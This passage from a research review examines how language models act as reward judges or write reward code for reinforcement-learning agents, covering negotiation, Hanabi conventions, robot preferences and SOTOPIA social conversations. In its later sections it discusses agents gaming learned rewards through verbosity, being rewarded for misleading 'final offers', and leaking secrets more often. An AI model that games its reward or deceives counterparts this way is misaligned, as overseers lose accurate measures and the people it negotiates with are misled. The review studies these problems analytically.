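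A labelling accuracy of 0.90 shows that the judge's answers were close to the researchers' rule, but none of the accuracy figures measures how close the rule is to what people mean by the word. The judge was not strictly necessary for these four styles, because a program can check things like whether a proposal occurs twice. The researchers could have computed the reward from the moves and points, with "no model in the loop", as Tabacof and Joglekar describe their own reward for a seller's utility. Kwon and colleagues had good reason to choose objectives they could check, because otherwise they could not have reported an accuracy. But their only evidence for objectives that nobody can write down comes from a small user study.

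### Ten users and the agents they trained

Each of the ten participants chose a style for a negotiating agent, either from the four above or in their own words, without seeing the researchers' definitions. Four chose accommodating styles such as "polite", "push-over", "considerate" and "compromising", two chose "versatile", and four chose assertive styles such as "stubborn", "competitive" and "ambitious". Each participant then read ten negotiations by an agent trained to score points and picked one that showed their style, one that did not, and a third of either kind. They labelled all three and briefly explained each label.

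For each participant, Kwon and colleagues trained one agent on the participant's examples and another on the same examples with the "Yes" and "No" labels swapped. Both agents played ten test negotiations, and the participant rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent matched the chosen style. Agents trained on the original labels averaged 3.72 and those trained on the swapped labels averaged 1.56, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

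The study shows that a person can, with a few minutes of effort, change an agent's behaviour in a direction they recognise. No researcher defined "considerate" for the judge, and the participants assessed the result themselves instead of relying on a formula. The agents exchanged moves instead of sentences, so the participant who asked for a "polite" agent must have seen politeness in the pattern of offers.

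The comparison was too easy for the ratings to show how closely the agent matched the person's intention. Suppose a participant wants a compromising agent and marks a negotiation "Yes, because Alice gave up the hat". In the reversed example shown to the judge, giving up the hat is a reason for "No". The agent trained with the original example learns to yield the hat, and the one trained with the reversed example learns to keep it. The participant will prefer the agent that yields, even if it yields every time and gets nothing in return. The study therefore distinguishes "compromising" from its opposite, but not from "push-over", "considerate" or "polite", which three other people may have had in mind.

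A rating of 3.72 out of 5 is somewhat informative on its own, since participants could have given both agents low marks. But an agent may look better than it is next to one trained to do the reverse. The study included neither an ordinary agent trained for points nor one trained on another participant's examples. Adding these would have made the test much harder. The study also reports only the average over all ten people, so there is no separate result for "compromising", and the four participants with accommodating styles would have been too few to give a reliable one.

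### Yes-or-no rewards and mixed rewards

Kwon and colleagues name the binary reward as a limitation. If the judge answers "Yes" both when Alice gives up the unwanted book and when she gives up the hat, she earns a reward of 1 for each, so training does not favour the real sacrifice.

The researchers planned to replace the model's "Yes" or "No" answer with the probability it assigns to "Yes". This would give a finer signal, but it probably wouldn't measure how much of a compromise a deal is. A model might be 95% sure that a tiny concession is a compromise, and only 60% sure that a generous but unusual deal is one.

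A newer design asks the judge for a score and adds it to the game's own payoffs. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), language models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for the reward

R = R_env + βR_reasoning,

where R_env is the payoff from the game and β is 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 provides R_reasoning, a score from 0 to 4 for the player's moral reasoning. The judge considers, among other things, whether the reasoning supports the action and whether the player seems to be gaming the judge.

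Under a mixed reward, an agent no longer succeeds by being stubborn and ending up with nothing, but somebody has to choose β, the weight on the judge's score. Suppose cooperation earns 3 points in a round and betrayal earns 5. With β at 0.5, the judge has to score the cooperator 4 points higher to make up for the lost 2, and 4 points is the full range of its scale. With a larger β, the agent would give up more of its own payoff for the judge's approval. The instruction to be "fair" does not specify how large β should be. The study also acknowledges that it did not check the judge against people's moral judgements.

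### One person's examples and newer judges

No one appears to have repeated the DealOrNoDeal experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test, but it leaves out the training and measures only whether a judge can learn one person's taste from a few annotated examples. The study recruited 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness and either chose one or declared themselves neutral. They then watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud.

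A language model received one to eight of a person's decisions and predicted that person's choices on 60 other pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over four models from 2024 and 2025. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%.

| What the judge received | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Decisions | 48.9% | 50.1% |
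| Decisions and a log of the person's clicks and reading | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Decisions and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Decisions, log and spoken reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

As in Kwon and colleagues' experiments, adding explanations helped most, but it raised accuracy over decisions alone by only 1.6 and 3.6 points, compared with about 32 in the Ultimatum Game. Most of this difference probably comes from the kind of explanation. "22 cents is less than $3" can be applied to every later case, whereas a remark about why one reply seemed more helpful may not apply to the next pair of replies. People with truly vague objectives will mostly give the second kind.

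The study added a control missing from the 2023 user study by also testing the judge with another annotator's examples instead of the person's own. This lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness, so the person's own examples did convey something about the individual, but not much. On average, the judge did not clearly beat a rule that always guesses the person's most frequent answer. In the roughly one in five cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judge predicted their answer 36–37% of the time, hardly better than chance.

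Results improved with more examples up to about four and then levelled off. The best consistent set-up, with eight explained examples, reached 58.1% for harmlessness and 55.8% for helpfulness. It is hard to say how much better a judge could do, because He, Qi and colleagues did not ask the annotators to judge the same pairs again later. If people contradict themselves in a quarter of cases, no judge could reach much more than 75%. People who often answered "neutral" on helpfulness, or who often disagreed with others, were the hardest to predict. This is a drawback for this use of a judge, because people with unusual views on what counts as considerate have the most to gain from a personal reward.

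Prompted judges have also struggled with personal taste in other recent tests. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B read a description of a user and chose between texts meant to suit that user. It was right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, while a reward model trained on users' data selected noticeably better texts. Correctness was judged by overlap with the words the user had written, which is a crude measure of preference. A larger judge might also have done better.

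*LLMAdBench* (2026) tested larger judges on advertising in chatbot replies, and also let people declare a tie. The eight prompted judges included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and the best of the eight matched people's choices 48% of the time in one set of results and 50% in the other. A majority vote among all eight did not do meaningfully better. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, reached 51% and 56%. Greater general ability does not seem to supply the missing information about what particular people like, though training on their choices recovers some of it.

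These figures are much lower than the 0.90 that GPT-3 achieved in DealOrNoDeal, although most of the judges are far more capable than GPT-3. GPT-3 had an easier task, because an exact rule determined every label and the explanations nearly stated it.

### How the choice of judge affects the reward

When the user's words and examples do not settle a case, the outcome depends on the judge's own tendencies. *JudgeProfile* (2026) examines these tendencies in 21 language models. Each model chose the better of two replies and compared them on 87 qualities, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. From these judgments, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave each quality in its overall choices.

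Two judges can disagree because they assess the replies' individual qualities differently or because they weight those qualities differently. To isolate the second cause, the researchers fitted every judge's weights to the same set of comparisons on the individual qualities. The weights still varied substantially between judges. Each judge's weights were similar when estimated from different halves of the data, so they reflect a stable preference rather than random noise.

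The study did not include negotiations, but a judge of "compromising" faces similar choices. It might look mainly at the final division, the number of concessions or Alice's tone. Two judges that weighed these differently could train different negotiators from the same prompt and the same three examples, and a user could not tell this from the prompt. Kwon and colleagues compared GPT-3 only with the weaker GPT-2, so their results do not show how far two capable judges would have agreed.

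Adjusting the weights brought all 21 judges closer to a set of reference labels, raising average agreement from 66.5% to 72.0%. A user could in principle correct a judge the same way, but would have to label enough examples to estimate the weights. Using only three annotated negotiations was supposed to avoid that work.

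## Instructions that guide action choice or become reward code

In the DealOrNoDeal experiments, GPT-3 answered a question after every negotiation, and its answer was the whole reward. Researchers can also use a language model before training starts. It can rate which actions fit a person's instruction, so that the agent favours those actions while it learns from the game's own score. Or it can write the reward function as a program, which then scores every step without further calls to the model. In both cases the task usually has a score already, and the instruction adds a preference about how the agent should earn it.

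### When several strategies score equally well

Agents that learn to cooperate through reinforcement learning often settle on one of many equally good conventions, like driving on the left rather than the right, and a person who joins them later may not know which. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, introduce instructRL, a method that lets a person choose the convention with a written instruction.

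Their small test game, Say-Select, also has two players called Alice and Bob, but here they are on the same team. There are five balls, each worth +1 or −1. Alice can see the values and Bob cannot. She says a number from 1 to 5, and he either takes a ball or quits, which ends the game. A ball he has taken goes back on the table and is worth −1 from then on. Most people would expect Bob to take the ball Alice names and to quit when she repeats a number. But the pair would score just as well if "1" meant ball 4 and "4" meant ball 1. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, Bob's policy differed from run to run. He earned full points with the Alice he had trained with, but a person would have struggled to guess how he would respond to each number.

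Hu and Sadigh gave Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner". GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, took this instruction and Alice's latest number as input and assigned a probability to each of Bob's possible actions. These probabilities are called a prior because they express what Bob should be expected to do before he has learned anything from points.

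Bob learns by Q-learning, a method that estimates the return Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s. An ordinary Q-learner mostly picks the action with the highest Q and occasionally tries a random one. With instructRL, it picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + λ log p(a | s, instruction),

where p is the language model's probability. The added term is a regulariser, meaning that it pulls learning towards one kind of solution. It affects which action Bob takes and which action he expects to take next, but it is not part of the reward, so Q still counts only points.

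The weight λ, which was 0.25 in this game, sets how many points the instruction can outweigh. Suppose the prior gives "take ball 3" a probability of 60% and "quit" 10%. The difference between their logarithms is 1.79, which λ reduces to an advantage of 0.45 points for taking the ball. If Alice has just said "3" for the second time, taking the ball loses a point and quitting loses nothing, so Bob quits, although the instruction does not mention quitting. With λ at 1, the advantage of 1.79 would outweigh the lost point.

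In all ten training runs, Alice and Bob arrived at the convention people would expect. GPT-J saw only Alice's latest number, so it could not have worked out when Bob should quit, and Bob learned this from the points instead.

Hu and Sadigh also built a version for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. It maximises

expected return − λ KL(π ‖ p),

where the KL term measures how far the agent's action probabilities π depart from the language model's.

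### Two conventions for Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game that researchers often use to test coordination. The two players try to play cards of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each sees the other's hand but not their own, so they depend on hints. To give a hint, a player points out all the partner's cards of one colour or rank. Hints are limited, and players regain them by discarding cards. After three wrong plays, the game ends with a score of zero.

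A hint can mean "play this card" or "keep this card, it is the last of its kind". Experienced players often use colour hints for cards to play and rank hints for cards to save. The reverse convention works equally well, but partners who follow different conventions will soon play the wrong cards.

Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction for each convention. The colour instruction was to play the cards whose colour the partner had just named and otherwise to consider giving a colour hint. They gave the language model, a version of GPT-3.5, the instruction, the partner's last move and one possible reply, and asked whether the agent should make that reply. They did not give it the rules or the cards on the table. There were only 3,852 such questions, so they collected all the answers before training. Using the model cost about $200 for the whole project, including experiments with the wording.

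In the Q-learning version, each approved action started with an advantage of 0.15 points over each disapproved one. Hu and Sadigh halved λ at regular intervals, reducing the advantage to less than 0.01 points by the end. An advantage this small can determine which convention the players adopt, because once one player treats colour hints as "play this", the other scores best by giving them with that meaning, and the instruction is no longer needed.

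The agents followed their instructions. The colour-trained agents mostly gave colour hints and played cards whose colour they knew, and the rank-trained agents did the same with ranks. An ordinary Q-learning agent mixed the two approaches. The instructions lowered scores only slightly, if at all. When playing with copies of themselves, the ordinary agents averaged 23.96 points with Q-learning and 24.25 with PPO, while the instructed agents averaged between 23.78 and 24.25.

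This was easier because Hu and Sadigh began with an agent that already knew how to play, gave both kinds of hint about equally and had no convention. The instruction only had to make the agent favour one of two habits it already had. The instruction also had to be present during training. When they added the prior to a Q-learning agent that had already been trained, its score with a colour-trained partner rose only from 21.86 to 22.04, and it played worse with copies of itself.

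### Playing with people who know the instruction

Ten people each played three games in random order: one with the ordinary Q-learning agent, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. The last column follows from the other two because a lost game scores zero.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost | Average of games not lost |
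|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 9.8 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.8 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.7 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

People did better with the agent trained on an instruction only when they knew the convention. They then lost only one game, while people who did not know it lost as often as with the ordinary agent. The drop in losses accounts for nearly all the improvement, since the scores of finished games barely differ. The people who read the instruction also agreed strongly that the agent followed it (6.0 out of 7) and that it helped them collaborate (6.2).

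The averages are rough because each row covers only ten games, but the gap between 18.7 and the other two is large. The study did not test people who had read a description of the ordinary agent's habits. That might have helped too, although a mixture of colour and rank hints is hard to sum up in a sentence. People who train their own partner will know the instruction because they wrote it, so the favourable condition is also the realistic one for them.

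The language model's mistakes probably harmed InstructRL less than they would have if the model had supplied the whole reward. With a simpler instruction, GPT-3.5 answered about 3% of the questions wrongly. Of its 113 mistakes in the colour version, 109 came after a rank hint, and systematic mistakes like these did great damage in the experiments of Yue and Vance. The InstructRL agents nevertheless played almost exactly like those trained on correct answers. The game's score probably corrected the errors, since playing a card at the wrong moment loses points regardless of the prior.

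The same dependence on the score limits what an instruction can achieve in a negotiation. In the dispute over the hat, 10–3 and 3–10 tied on total welfare, and an instruction to yield the hat could settle which one Alice aims for. If the reward is Alice's own points, she loses 7 by yielding the hat, and a push of 0.15 would not change her choice. Someone would have to raise λ until the instruction outweighed those 7 points.

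### Language models that write the reward

Turning instructions into reward code began with robots. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), Yu, Gileadi and colleagues had GPT-4 translate requests, such as making a robot dog stand on two feet, into target heights and angles, which a planning program then tried to reach. Eureka, another 2023 system, had GPT-4 write the whole reward function without a template and revise it according to how well the agent performed (described in Mo, 2026, *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*).

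Those systems aimed mainly at getting a task done. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) ask for code that also rewards a particular way of doing it. In Rescue World, one of their three simulated settings, a robot collects food and medical supplies on a grid and delivers them. It earns 30 points per delivery and loses 1 per step. The user also wants the robot to finish delivering one type of supply before starting on the other, and to avoid yellow danger zones while carrying something, though it may cross them on the way to a pick-up.

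### Why one reward for each step is not enough

Most earlier reward code computes a reward r(s, a) from only the current state and action. Qian and colleagues call such code flat. Suppose the robot has delivered one food parcel and one medical kit, and one of each remains. The state is the same whichever it delivered last, so a flat reward must give the same number for picking up food in both cases, even though the user wants food next in one case and medicine in the other.

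A careful programmer can sometimes get around this. The example map in the prompt has two items of each type, so if one food parcel and two medical kits remain, the last delivery must have been food. But this depends on the starting numbers and fails once the robot has delivered one of each.

Flat rewards also do not depend on what the agent is currently trying to do. In iTHOR, a simulated household, the user wants a robot to keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg, but not while handling an apple. When the robot walks past the stool with empty hands, it looks the same in either case, so a flat reward can only penalise both trips or neither.

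Qian and colleagues solve this by dividing the decision. A high-level policy chooses the next subtask, such as "fetch food", and a low-level policy chooses the steps that carry it out. Each has its own reward:

high level: r_H(previous subtask, state, next subtask)

low level: r_L(state, current subtask, action)

The high-level reward can encode preferences about the order of subtasks because it depends on the previous subtask. The low-level reward can encode preferences about how the agent performs only some subtasks. Both are added to existing rewards that the researchers supply for completing the task and each subtask.

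### From a sentence to code

GPT-4o writes eight versions of the code from a description of the task and the size of its rewards, part of the simulator's source code, a list of subtasks and actions, and the user's preference in plain English. A program discards versions that do not compile or that refer to information the agent does not have. The researchers then train low-level policies, keep those that can complete the subtasks, and train high-level policies on top of them. Finally, they keep the agents that complete the whole task. None of these checks measures whether an agent follows the user's preference.

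For the wish about finishing one type of supply first, the code that GPT-4o wrote comes down to this:

```
if next_pickup == last_delivered and remaining[next_pickup] > 0:
    reward = 5
else:
    reward = 0
```

The code for the danger zones is equally short:

```
if subtask == "deliver" and square == "yellow zone":
    reward = -5
else:
    reward = 0
```

GPT-4o also wrote a flat version from a single prompt that contained both wishes and no information about subtasks. The example that Qian and colleagues print penalises danger zones sensibly. For the order of deliveries, it creates a variable for the last item delivered, sets it to −1 and includes a note that the value should come from context. The variable never changes, and no item has the code −1, so the robot never receives the ordering bonus.

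The user's sentence contains neither the 5 nor the −5. In Rescue World the 5 may not matter much, because the robot in the example map returns to the same drop-off point after each delivery, so the order hardly changes how far it travels. In iTHOR, where the robot had to alternate between apples and eggs, the researchers found that success depended heavily on the size of the bonus. So they told GPT-4o how many steps a subtask can take, and asked it to make the bonus much larger than the total penalty for those steps but smaller than the reward for the task.

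### Results against flat rewards

The table gives the percentage of agents that followed the stated preferences perfectly. For code written by GPT-4o, it counts only agents that completed the task. The kitchen setting has no low-level preference because its steps are fixed in advance.

| Setting and preference | GPT-4o, flat | GPT-4o, two levels | Expert, flat | Expert, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
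| Rescue World: one supply type at a time, no danger zones while carrying | 12.5% | 69% | 0% | 80% |
| iTHOR: alternate apples and eggs, avoid the stool on egg trips | 0% | 62.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Kitchen: chop tomato, then onion, then lettuce | 10% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Rewards on two levels did much better than flat rewards in all three settings, but for different reasons. In Rescue World and iTHOR, even experts failed with flat rewards, which fits the argument about missing information. In the kitchen, an expert's flat reward worked perfectly, because the state shows which vegetables the agent has chopped. GPT-4o had trouble writing the code for the kitchen because it had to infer from coordinates what the agent was chopping. A stronger model might manage this, so the kitchen gap may reflect the limits of GPT-4o more than the limits of flat rewards.

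The comparison also somewhat favoured the two-level method, because the researchers had already divided the task into subtasks and separated the user's wishes into one about order and one about manner. A person who says "be careful with the eggs" hasn't divided up the task or their wishes in this way.

The percentages leave out discarded attempts and would be lower if those were counted. GPT-4o wrote 24 candidates for each condition. In Rescue World, 9 of the 13 two-level agents that completed the task (69%) did everything the user asked, so fewer than half of the 24 candidates produced such an agent. Someone still has to watch these 13 agents to find the ones that behave as asked.

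Qian and colleagues asked 30 people without special expertise, 15 for Rescue World and 15 for the kitchen, to watch videos and rate from 1 to 5 how well the agent followed the written preferences. The participants did not know which method had produced the agent.

| Preference | Flat | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: one supply type at a time | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue World: overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
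| Kitchen: chopping order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

Participants rated the two methods similarly for the danger zones, as expected, since the state shows whether the robot is carrying something. They saw only agents that had completed the task, so their ratings do not reflect how often each method fails to complete it.

The ratings confirm that people can see the difference, but these preferences are not vague. The study recruited 40 people and dropped those who misread the preferences, for instance by answering wrongly when asked whether the robot may cross a danger zone while delivering food. A similar question about a "considerate" robot would often have no correct answer, and two attentive participants could disagree about it.

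### The claim that reward engineering is ending

Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, argue that hand-made rewards for groups of agents are becoming obsolete and that objectives in ordinary language will replace them. Such rewards are hard to design because it is often unclear which agent deserves credit for a joint result, and because each agent's situation changes as the others learn. Su and colleagues expect language to help in three ways. A phrase such as "collaborate efficiently" carries meaning that a weighted sum of measurements loses. A language model can revise the reward when agents start to exploit it. And people can read and approve a plainly worded objective more easily than a list of weights.

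This position paper proposes five experiments but does not report any. Much of its evidence comes from single robots. It cites Eureka, whose rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 robotics tasks. It acknowledges that direct demonstrations with several agents "remain limited".

Hanabi does involve two agents, and a sentence of instruction did what would otherwise have required a specially designed reward or a large record of human games. But the agents still learned to play from the game's points, so the instruction did not replace the reward. Hu and Sadigh note that even the largest language model of the time could not play Hanabi at a human level. The points also went to the team as a whole, so the instruction never had to settle a conflict between the players. Su and colleagues count such conflicts among the main difficulties of designing rewards for several agents. One of their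 proposed experiments would test the claim more fairly by using language-written rewards in games where individual and collective interests diverge.

The experiments of Qian and colleagues involve one agent at a time and keep the hand-made rewards for completing tasks and subtasks. They support only the claim that a language model can write the additional code for a clearly stated preference. Even then, the researchers had to advise GPT-4o on the size of the bonus in iTHOR. "Collaborate efficiently" would likewise have to become a weighted sum of terms before an agent could train on it. The language model would choose the weights, which saves labour, but the relative importance of each term would still have to be decided.

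Su and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction to "cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping, and that different models may turn the same words into different rewards. Mo's method tries to detect unclear parts of reward code by checking how closely each part matches other code in its text and function. This may catch inconsistency, but it would not catch a model that always took "compromising" to mean equal points, because all the versions of its code would agree.

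A plain-language description also reveals less about the agent's training than it seems to, because the agent trains on the code. A manager who approved the sentence about finishing one type of supply first would also have approved the flat version, in which the agent never receives the bonus.

### Inspecting code and recognising actions

The strongest reason to use code in a negotiation is that someone can read it before training. If a language model translated "compromising" into equal points, a reader could notice that the code would reward Alice and Bob for failing to agree about the hat. With a prompted judge, people might notice the same mistake only after Alice had learned to block every deal. But reading the code takes some skill. The flat kitchen code that Qian and colleagues print swaps the horizontal and vertical directions, so it checks the square to the agent's left when the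 agent moves up. The automatic checks would not catch this, because the program compiles and uses only permitted information.

Reward code can only use information that a program can compute. The simulators provide danger zones, distances and types of supply, and DealOrNoDeal provides scores and repeated offers. No variable records whether Alice listened to Bob's reasons, and a program that counted the word "sorry" instead would reward an agent for apologising even if it conceded nothing.

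InstructRL needs no such measurement. The language model only has to judge from a description whether an action fits the instruction, and it might well judge that "give Bob the hat he said he needs" fits "be considerate". But it is limited to what the description contains. In Hanabi, its input covered only the partner's last move, and the description of a rank hint omitted the rank. With so little information, it could not apply an instruction never to repeat an offer, or tell whether Alice had made a real concession or given up something she never wanted. A longer description could include the earlier offers and Alice's private values, but each negotiation would then produce new situations, so the researchers could no longer collect every answer in advance. Some actions, such as setting the joint angles of a robot arm (Hu and Sadigh's example), have no useful description at all.

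Both methods cost less than a judge that reads every episode. Su and colleagues put the price of one GPT-4 call at between 1 and 10 cents. Training a Hanabi agent by Q-learning involved 250,000 batches of 128 games. If each game were new, judging them all would cost at least $320,000 at that price, compared with the $200 that Hu and Sadigh spent. Judging the roughly 30,700 negotiations in Liu and colleagues' training run would cost between about $300 and $3,000. Price is therefore a weaker reason to prefer code or a prior for a negotiator, and the choice depends more on whether the desired conduct shows up in the numbers, in a single move, or only over the whole conversation.

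## Scoring a social conversation turn by turn

Consideration for another person often shows only over a whole conversation, but a single score at the end does not show how much each remark contributed, a problem known as credit assignment. Scoring each remark as the agent makes it does not solve this problem, because a question or a concession may not help until several turns later. Researchers have worked on the problem in SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which language models play characters with private goals. Their rewards count the agent's own success along with other qualities, such as its relationship with the other character.

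### SOTOPIA's seven scores

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023) introduced an environment for measuring the social intelligence of language models. Each episode has a scenario and two characters, each with a profile and a goal that the other cannot see. The models play these characters by speaking, gesturing and acting. Afterwards, a language model or a person reads the conversation and rates each character on seven dimensions.

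The table shows a sample rating. Donovan wants his friend Noah to watch a comedy with him, but Noah would prefer a different film. Donovan gives his reasons and offers to buy Noah a bubble tea, and Noah agrees.

| Dimension | Range | Donovan's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 9 | He adapts his argument to Noah's replies |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 3 | The friendship seems stronger |
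| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | 2 | He learns nothing new |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | 0 | He does not reveal his secret |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0 | He breaks no rule or law |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | −1 | He pays for the tea |
| Goal | 0 to 10 | 9 | Noah agrees to the comedy |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven scores, which is 3.1 here. The written reasons twice describe the result as a compromise, although Donovan gets the film he wanted in exchange for a drink.

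*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's ratings of whole conversations as a training signal as well as a test.

### Dividing the credit after the conversation

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, gave each utterance its own reward. They had GPT-4o play both characters in 100 scenarios. Once a conversation was over, GPT-4o read all of it and rated how much each utterance by one character had contributed to a given dimension, from 0 for no effect to 3 for a significant one. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this rating is the utterance's attribution A. The reward for utterance aₜ in conversation τ is

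rₜ = G × A(aₜ, τ),

where G is the score for the whole conversation. A helpful remark therefore earns less if the conversation fails.

The final version of the method, Sotopia-RL, repeats this for goal, relationship and knowledge. It rescales the rewards on each dimension from 0 to 1 and averages the three.

In one of the printed conversations, set on a cold camping night, Naomi wants Sophia to share the only blanket. Suppose a simplified version has three utterances by Naomi and ends with scores of 8 for goal, 3 for relationship and 6 for knowledge. Suppose also that rewards in the training data range from 0 to 10 for goal, 0 to 5 for relationship and 0 to 10 for knowledge.

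| Naomi's utterance | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how Sophia is coping with the cold | 0 × 8 = 0 | ⅓ × 3 = 1 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 0.27 |
| Offers to stay close to the fire | ⅓ × 8 = 2.7 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0 × 6 = 0 | 0.29 |
| Proposes sharing the blanket | 1 × 8 = 8 | ⅓ × 3 = 1 | 0 × 6 = 0 | 0.33 |

The last utterance scores (8/10 + 1/5 + 0/10) / 3 = 0.33. If only the goal counted, the three utterances would score 0, 0.27 and 0.80, and Naomi would have no reason to ask how Sophia was. With all three dimensions, the question scores almost as high as the request.

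The formula does not specify whether the highest and lowest rewards come from one conversation or from the whole training set. If they came from one conversation, G would cancel out, and Naomi's request would earn the same goal reward whether or not Sophia shared the blanket. The formula can also penalise the wrong utterances when a conversation harms the relationship. If the relationship score is −3, an utterance with an attribution of 1 earns −3, the lowest reward possible in that conversation. This makes sense if the attribution measures responsibility for the harm. But in the instructions to GPT-4o, a higher rating means an improvement in the relationship, so the most conciliatory remark would receive the largest penalty.

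### From labels to a trained agent

GPT-4o assigns these labels after the conversation ends, but an agent in training needs a reward before then. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the label from the utterance and the conversation up to that point. The model minimises squared error, so it learns to predict the average label for similar utterances. If similar offers received 0.8 when the partner accepted and 0.2 when the partner refused, and both happened equally often, the model predicts 0.5.

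A second copy of Qwen2.5-7B served as the agent. It first learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. Then, at many points in such conversations, it wrote 16 alternative utterances, and training made those with above-average predicted rewards more likely. Because the conversation did not continue after each alternative, the agent learned about later consequences only through the reward model's prediction.

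Agents trained on labels that GPT-4o assigned after seeing the whole conversation scored 7.81 out of 10 for goal completion. When GPT-4o had to label each utterance using only the conversation up to that point, the score fell to 6.69, slightly below the 6.76 of an agent trained only by imitation.

Labelling utterances once the outcome is known can also reward dishonest tactics that worked. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim may help a negotiator get a better outcome. GPT-4o is instructed to label an utterance by how critical it was and to ignore its quality. A false "final offer" that secures a deal would therefore probably earn a high goal label, just as it earned a high reward when negotiators were rewarded on price. SOTOPIA's score for social rules could penalise the lie, but the reward does not include that score.

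### Comparing rewards on difficult scenarios

The next table gives results on SOTOPIA-hard, a set of 14 scenarios that are difficult for models. GPT-4o was the judge, and the partner was the agent trained only by imitation.

| Reward used in training | Goal score | Relationship score |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 2.49 |
| Goal, with equal credit for every utterance | 5.61 | 1.84 |
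| Goal, with all credit for one utterance | 6.64 | 2.74 |
| Goal, with a fixed total of credit to share out | 6.74 | 1.82 |
| Goal, with a separate rating for each utterance | 7.21 | 2.49 |
| Knowledge, with separate ratings | 6.93 | 2.56 |
| Relationship, with separate ratings | 7.24 | 3.61 |
| Goal, knowledge and relationship, with separate ratings | 7.81 | 3.41 |

Three of the four ways of rewarding the goal did no better than imitation, and giving every utterance equal credit did much worse. How the reward was assigned to individual utterances therefore mattered more than what was rewarded.

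Rewarding only the relationship produced about the same goal score as rewarding only the goal, and a much better relationship. One explanation is that people, or models playing people, grant requests more readily to someone who treats them well. It may also be that GPT-4o, which supplied the labels and the final scores, rates a warm conversation highly on everything. In either case, the scenarios are a weak test of how the agent would choose between its goal and the relationship, because they seldom forced it to. In the dispute over the hat, though, only one player can get it, however warm the conversation.

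The small differences in the table deserve little weight, because Yu and colleagues report two goal scores for the full method with GPT-4o as partner, 7.17 and 7.39, from what appears to be the same test.

### A gain that human raters barely confirmed

Yu and colleagues claim that their improvement does not come from reward hacking, which they define as a gain that depends on one partner or one judge, or that does not carry over to people. To test for it, they paired the agent with five partners and had five models judge it. The full method beat both imitation and the goal-only reward in every case. Its advantage over imitation ranged from 0.17 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as partner to 1.48 with GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the improvement does not depend on one partner or one judge.

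The comparison with human raters is less reassuring.

| Agent | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Goal-only reward | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Full method | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Scores from GPT-4o and the human raters rose by similar amounts between SOTOPIA-π and the goal-only reward, 0.37 and 0.39 points. Between the goal-only reward and the full method, GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.60 points and the human raters' by only 0.09. Scores from the other four model judges rose by 0.56 to 0.90 points over that second step, but agreement among model judges cannot rule out a mistake they all share.

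The human result does not prove that they share one. It is based on 28 conversations per agent, each rated by two people. If goal scores vary by about two points from one conversation to the next, the difference between two agents' averages has a standard error of about half a point. A measured improvement of 0.09 could easily reflect a real improvement of 0.60 or none at all. The GPT-4o figures are also identical to those for the whole of SOTOPIA-hard, so they probably cover many conversations that the human raters did not score.

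Length is one feature that might have raised scores from models more than scores from people. The full method's agent used 77 words per utterance, against 52 for the goal-only agent and 37 for the imitator. Yu and colleagues present this as a sign of richer conversation, but it could equally be the verbosity that often accompanies reward hacking in language models. An utterance can earn credit on three dimensions at once, so a reply that contains a kind remark, a piece of information and a request has an advantage over a short one. The study does not compare utterances of similar length, which would help to separate the two explanations.

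The agent also became less discreet. Across all 90 SOTOPIA scenarios, the average secret score fell from −0.09 for the imitator to −0.61 for the full method. A score of −10 means that a character revealed a critical secret, so an average of −0.61 is equivalent to about six such leaks per hundred conversations. The reward doesn't account for secrets, and a character who shares them may well seem friendlier. The overall average still rose from 3.55 to 3.94 because of gains on other dimensions, though a person whose agent disclosed something private might not find those gains worth the loss.

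### Criteria and weights that change as people talk

Sotopia-RL improves one utterance at a time, but the agent's conversations last many turns. In *SOCIALRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on whole conversations, typically of 10 to 20 turns. After each turn, a language model wrote two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six dimensions and checked the agent's reply against them. Two dimensions, goal advancement and strategic positioning, concern the goal. The others are relational attunement, persona consistency, contextual coherence and turn quality, which covers qualities such as brevity and not stalling.

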